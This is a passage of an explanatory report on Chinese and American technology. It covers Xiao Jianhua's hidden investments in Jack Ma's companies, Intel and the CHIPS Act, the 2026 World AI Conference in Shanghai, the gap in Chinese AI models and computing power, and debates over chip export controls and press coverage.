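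ANDE knew who its customers were, so its connection to the police was more direct than KKR's, which ran through Cue and a disputed partnership. But police forces everywhere use DNA to solve ordinary crimes, and a sale does not show that officers used ANDE's machines for the national database. There is more specific evidence against Thermo Fisher, another American company. *China Is Collecting DNA From Tens of Millions of Men and Boys*, in The New York Times, reports that the company sold the Chinese police testing kits made to their specifications and that its equipment helped them build the database. Thermo Fisher defended its business after American lawmakers criticised it.

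### Xiao Jianhua's hidden stakes in Jack Ma's companies

Records in several countries named Cue's owners, but the financier Xiao Jianhua took care to keep his name out of the records, so reporters needed leaked documents to find his investments. In July 2024, Northrop, her colleague Eliot Chen and Michael Forsythe of The New York Times reported that Xiao had secretly invested in the businesses of Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, in deals worth at least $1 billion.

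Xiao made his fortune partly by helping relatives of senior Chinese officials move money abroad and trade assets. Chinese agents seized him in Hong Kong in 2017, and he is serving 13 years in prison for bribery and corruption. In 2018, a former employee of his company, Tomorrow Group, gave the Times the documents, according to The Wire China's *Making Sense of Xiao Jianhua's Empire* (2024). The Times brought in The Wire China five years later. The reporters reviewed more than 2,000 documents, including bank statements, contracts and spreadsheets, and checked transactions against corporate filings and interviews. Two former employees confirmed that the documents were genuine.

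Xiao relied on proxies, people who own shares on paper for someone else. The most important was Huang Youlong, a friend of Ma's who was married to the film star Zhao Wei.

| Investment | Owner on paper | Xiao's part |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 2011 | A shell company owned by a 24-year-old woman | His $25 million stake was worth $160 million when Alibaba went public in 2014 |
| Alibaba Pictures, 2014 | Huang and Zhao, with 9 per cent | His company paid 60 per cent of the roughly $400 million price and lent Huang $125 million towards the rest |
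| Yunfeng Financial, a Hong Kong brokerage, 2015 | Four offshore companies and one owned by Huang | His network controlled about a third of the shares, more than Ma did |
| Ant Group, Ma's payments company, 2020 | People and companies in his network | They held about 0.1 per cent, worth an estimated $307 million at the expected share price |

An ownership database would have shown the woman's name or Huang's, but connecting either of them to Xiao required the internal contracts and spreadsheets. Once reporters knew who the proxies were, public records became useful again. The figure for Ant, for example, came from WireScreen.

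The documents contain no evidence that Ma knew about any of this. A former senior executive at Tomorrow Group said that, as far as the company knew, he did not. Through a lawyer for Alibaba, Ma denied ever having a business relationship with Xiao, and the lawyer said that, as far as Alibaba knew, the alleged connections had no "basis in fact". Ant and Yunfeng also said they knew of no link to Xiao. Huang did not respond to questions.

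The denial that the connections existed conflicts with the documents and with the executive's own account. The denial that Ma knew about them is more credible, though there are some hints that he knew more. A person close to Xiao said the two men met in 2013, and a former executive at the brokerage called Huang "Jack's eyes and ears" in the negotiations over its sale. But the meeting doesn't show that the men made a deal, and Huang could have represented Ma while hiding where his own money came from. The Wire China went further than the reporters' evidence when it told its newsletter readers that the two billionaires had been "secretly involved" in deals together.

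Much of Alibaba's political backing was public. In 2011 foreigners owned more than 70 per cent of the company, and its founder, Jack Ma, wanted more Chinese shareholders. By 2014 investors in Alibaba and its affiliates included firms owned or run by relatives of six current or former members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, according to The Wire China. Alibaba said it had never sought investors for their political connections.

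In 2020 Chinese regulators halted Ant's stock market listing at the last minute. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, told the reporters that the authorities saw worrying parallels between Ant and Xiao's group, because one man dominated each. A bank that Xiao had controlled went bankrupt that year. But Ma had also publicly criticised China's financial regulators shortly before the planned listing, and nothing in the investigation shows that officials stopped it because of Xiao's small stake.

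## Competition between the United States and China in chips and AI

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of China in technologies such as semiconductors, and that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He spoke three weeks before the first broad chip controls, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

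A country can lead in chips and AI by having more capable top models, cheaper and more widely used models, more AI chips and computing power, or better chip manufacturing. It can lead on one of these and trail on another. American companies design the best AI chips but rely on a Taiwanese company to make most of them. Chinese developers are short of chips but still attract American customers.

Northrop's "The Chip Champion?", which The Wire China published in April 2022, is about manufacturing. Her July 2026 article for the Journal, from an AI conference in Shanghai, is about the companies that develop AI. Her investigation of Winninc was about the supply of ordinary chips to Russia, so it does not show how much computing power China has for AI.

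While she was at the Post, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek became famous and President Trump loosened the chip controls. Little if any of her Post reporting on AI companies, chips or lobbying is freely available, so her coverage of Washington's China policy in those years is hard to assess. CSET's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* (2026) describes a Post article on how Chinese models were narrowing the gap, but that article came out on 22 July 2026, after she had left.

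### Intel and American chipmaking

"The Chip Champion?", published in The Wire China, begins at the 2022 State of the Union address, to which President Biden invited Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, as a special guest. Presidents usually invite veterans or nurses. Intel both designs and makes chips, and had $79 billion in annual revenue and 121,000 employees.

Washington wanted to keep China out of the advanced chip supply chain and bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. Intel, which had fallen behind in recent years, was its "only homegrown shot", according to The Wire China's summary of Northrop's article. Northrop reported that the company was reinventing itself while trying to persuade the government that its strength was also the country's. The Wire China's newsletter *Course Corrections* (2022) added that Intel's pitch might require America to borrow from the Chinese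 Communist Party's industrial policy.

Two months later Intel postponed the groundbreaking ceremony for a $20 billion factory in Ohio because Congress had not yet approved the subsidies the company wanted, which showed that Intel's interests and the country's could differ. Fortune (2022) reported Gelsinger's warning that without the money Intel would invest "a lot more in Europe", where it already planned to spend about $35 billion. He said the industry was not looking for handouts and that the subsidies would only make America roughly competitive with other regions.

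Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act that summer. Intel became its largest beneficiary, with $7.86 billion in direct subsidies, according to Caixin Global's *Chen Liwu's Dramatic Rescue of Intel* (2025). Intel still fell behind on its Ohio factory, which it had planned to open in 2025. Fortune reported in February of that year that the factory would be several years late, after Gelsinger's departure and other setbacks.

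In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take about a tenth of Intel's shares in exchange for grants that the government had promised but not yet paid. The comparison with Chinese industrial policy, which had seemed like a newsletter's exaggeration in 2022, was now fairly accurate. A month later Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment in Intel, and Intel's shares rose 30 per cent, Fortune reported.

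Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has long been a prolific investor in China's chip industry, which complicates the idea of a national champion. The Wire China quoted a source who called him the "poster child" for more government intervention. Washington was therefore relying on a man who had made the kind of investments that its outbound investment rules try to limit.

Whether America still needs Intel depends on what "homegrown" means. Taiwan's TSMC earned its first profit from its Arizona subsidiary, more than $150 million, in the first half of 2025, according to Semafor's *The US needs a chips game changer. Intel isn't that*. If Washington mainly wants factories that a blockade of Taiwan could not cut off, TSMC's Arizona factories qualify, at least while the company can keep supplying them with engineers and know-how. If it wants an American company that can make the most advanced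 chips, Intel remains the obvious candidate. Semafor thought it sensible to keep Intel alive in the short term, but warned that cuts to academic research made America less likely to produce the next TSMC.

### The 2026 Shanghai conference

Northrop and her colleague Raffaele Huang published "China's Top AI Event Delivers Message to the U.S.: We're Coming for You" on 20 July 2026, according to a Hoover Institution reading list. The event was the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The article is behind the Journal's paywall, and its headline is weak evidence of what the reporters concluded because editors usually write headlines.

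Other accounts show why an American newspaper might describe the conference as a challenge. Xi Jinping attended for the first time since the conference began in 2018, and the authorities used it to launch a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*. Xi offered to share Chinese technology and expertise with poorer countries. TaiwanPlus' *China Challenges US Dominance at Global AI Conference* described this as a rival to "Pax Silica", a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals.

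More than 1,100 companies took part in the exhibition. Sixth Tone's opinion article *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up* describes an industry trying to cut its computing costs, put AI agents to work, manage new risks and find lasting business models. DW reported that robots cooked meals inside and directed traffic outside.

Xi also spoke about the risk of people losing control of AI, apparently for the first time in public. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of scholars' comments on the speech, he may be worried that AI systems will behave unpredictably, but neither the speech nor other policy signals made it clear that China's leaders share the concerns of the international AI safety community.

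### How close Chinese models are

Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released its Kimi K3 model the same month. Experts told AP (2026) that K3 and a June model from Z.ai, another Chinese start-up, were nearly as intelligent as the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing platform Arena, said Chinese models still lagged American leaders when judged on their full range of abilities. Both can be true because a model may match the leaders at coding and research but fall behind them elsewhere.

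K3's quality also doesn't clearly show what Moonshot can do alone. The Trump administration accused the company of secretly exploiting Anthropic's Claude Fable to build K3, though not necessarily of breaking the law. American companies have made similar accusations of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Beijing calls the accusations groundless. If they are true, Chinese models' closeness to American ones depends partly on continued access to American models. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times cited, without disputing it, a CNBC report that limits on distillation and on Nvidia chips could widen the gap through 2027 (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

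Chinese developers have done best on price and adoption. In the month before the AP story, the five most popular models on OpenRouter, which tracks the use of different companies' models, were all Chinese. One American executive compared a price of a few cents for a million tokens, the word fragments that models produce, with $30 to $50 for an American model. He thought more than 90 per cent of people did not need the best model. The chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had moved many of his daily tasks to K3 within days of its release.

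These figures somewhat exaggerate China's commercial success. Programmers who use OpenRouter can switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than a large company with a long contract does. Kimi had more than 930,000 downloads in the week after K3's release, but fewer than a tenth were in the United States. Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions because demand nearly exhausted its capacity. Low prices can also mean large losses. Z.ai lost 4.7 billion yuan last year, about six and a half times its revenue.

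US policy has occasionally helped Chinese competitors. In June 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which kept them offline for more than two weeks. Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model soon after the controls began. Angelopoulos said that restricting an American model can "immediately create an opening" for a Chinese one.

### Computing power and Chinese chips

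The American lead in computing power is much larger. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap", that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, and China could have many smaller ones. But Rhodium Group compared the two countries' totals, including foreign computing power that Chinese companies can use, and also found that America had several times as much.

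Rhodium's researchers projected the ratio under two American policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 chips.

| American policy | US computing power as a multiple of China's, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
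|---|---|---|---|
| Rent to Chinese companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

China narrows the gap in most of these cases but does not catch up by 2030 in any of them. The result depends heavily on how many chips Chinese factories can make. Rhodium thought a muddled policy between the two was most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and technology executives' influence at the White House rises and falls. The November 2026 rule on renting leaves room for such a policy. It gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to Wang (2026) in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*.

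Comparisons of individual chips favour America too. In a piece for the Hudson Institute, David Feith wrote that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, then three months on the market, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

Yet Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports, citing a person familiar with the discussions, that Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025 partly because he had concluded that Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them in each system. This uses more electricity, which China has in abundance. But it also requires more chips, and Epoch notes that Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, so China may not be able to build enough of these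 systems even if each one performs well.

Chinese developers are nonetheless using these chips in live products. In December 2026 DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in "DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips". DeepSeek's statement is about running a finished model. It isn't evidence that Huawei's chips can train a leading model well, which is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks.

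Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, an opinion article that blames US export controls for the growth. The 2026 figure averages $3 billion a quarter. Nvidia's licensed sales in China were about four-fifths of that in the last quarter before it stopped shipping, so Chinese companies still wanted American chips when both governments let them buy.

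### What export controls have achieved

Supporters say the controls have kept China short of computing power. Feith attributes much of the growing gap between American and Chinese chips to American and allied controls. After Trump approved the H200 for China, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that Huawei could not catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* called the H200 the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) warned that the administration, frightened by China's controls on rare earths, might be giving up a long-term advantage for short-term stability.

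Opponents of export controls argue that companies that cannot buy American chips will help Chinese suppliers improve. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicted that this would eventually weaken American leadership, and recommended selling to the Chinese market. *In the shadow of U.S. export controls, China rallies its own chip* (Ruwitch, 2025) reported that by December 2025 Chinese chipmakers were hurrying to end their dependence on Western technology, even as Trump prepared to relax the rules. The analyst Paul Triolo told DW that the attempt to slow advanced Chinese AI had failed at many levels and had damaged American companies' research budgets and supply chains.

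The controls could have both slowed Chinese AI and encouraged Chinese chipmaking. Moonshot's trouble meeting demand is consistent with the first effect, and Huawei's sales are consistent with the second. But it is unclear how much the controls contributed to either, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them, or how much Beijing would have spent on its own chip industry.

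The H200 case is a problem for the Brookings recommendation. An American official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China two months after Trump allowed sales (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). Beijing's policy of self-reliance later became the main obstacle to sales. Ending the controls would not necessarily end that policy, although the controls may have made Beijing more determined to pursue it.

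Rhodium's projections suggest that America would have about five times China's computing power in 2030 under either policy, even if the opponents are entirely right that strict controls make Chinese chip production grow quickly while renting keeps it slow. If strict controls have a weaker effect on Chinese production, America comes out further ahead. The comparison assumes that slow and fast growth mean much the same under both policies, and it leaves out the revenue American companies would lose. It also stops in 2030, when a China with its own successful chip industry would be much harder to restrict.

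How much the later years matter depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think that models able to build their successors without human help could give the leading country a decisive advantage. They also argue that America can slow its own development for safety only if China slows too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang sees such models as ordinary progress and would rather keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. A few years' lead matters far more if Anthropic is right. Companies on both sides of this debate have money at stake.

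### Criticisms of press coverage

Some critics think journalists force Chinese technology into a story about national rivalry. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a chatbot that matched recent OpenAI models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day, a record for any company, according to the Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* (2025). The investor Marc Andreessen called the release "AI's Sputnik moment", and the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) observed that much of the press coverage also treated it as a geopolitical event.

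Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, argued more broadly that American politicians use "national security" as a vague name for protecting American economic power, and asked why a sale between two willing companies should be a security matter. He underrates the military uses of AI chips, which are a real reason for some controls. But he is right that the phrase can also cover ordinary protection from competition.

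The Hoover reading list that included Northrop's Shanghai article gives some support to the complaint about the press. Most of its eight headlines from that week in July 2026 were about a contest between China and the West, but Hoover's staff chose them for readers interested in policy, so they are not a fair sample. The rivalry is also real, and a reporter who left it out would miss much of the story. Sullivan demanded the largest possible lead, and Xi used the conference to promote a Chinese alternative to American leadership.

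Focusing only on rivalry between the two countries leaves out too much. Chinese developers are also competing fiercely with one another, as Angelopoulos pointed out, and that helps explain their low prices and their interest in foreign customers. Northrop has also covered Chinese technology companies outside the frame of rivalry. In the same week as "The Chip Champion?", she reported on unprecedented layoffs at China's largest internet companies after a regulatory crackdown and a weak economy. She treated the layoffs as a sign that growth was faltering in a once-booming industry, which would not have fit a story about an unstoppable competitor.

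Other critics say the press overstates how close Chinese AI is to American AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, made this objection to a 2026 Journal article on cybersecurity. Northrop did not write that article, and the objection does not easily apply to her Shanghai piece, because "We're Coming for You" implies that the speaker is still behind.
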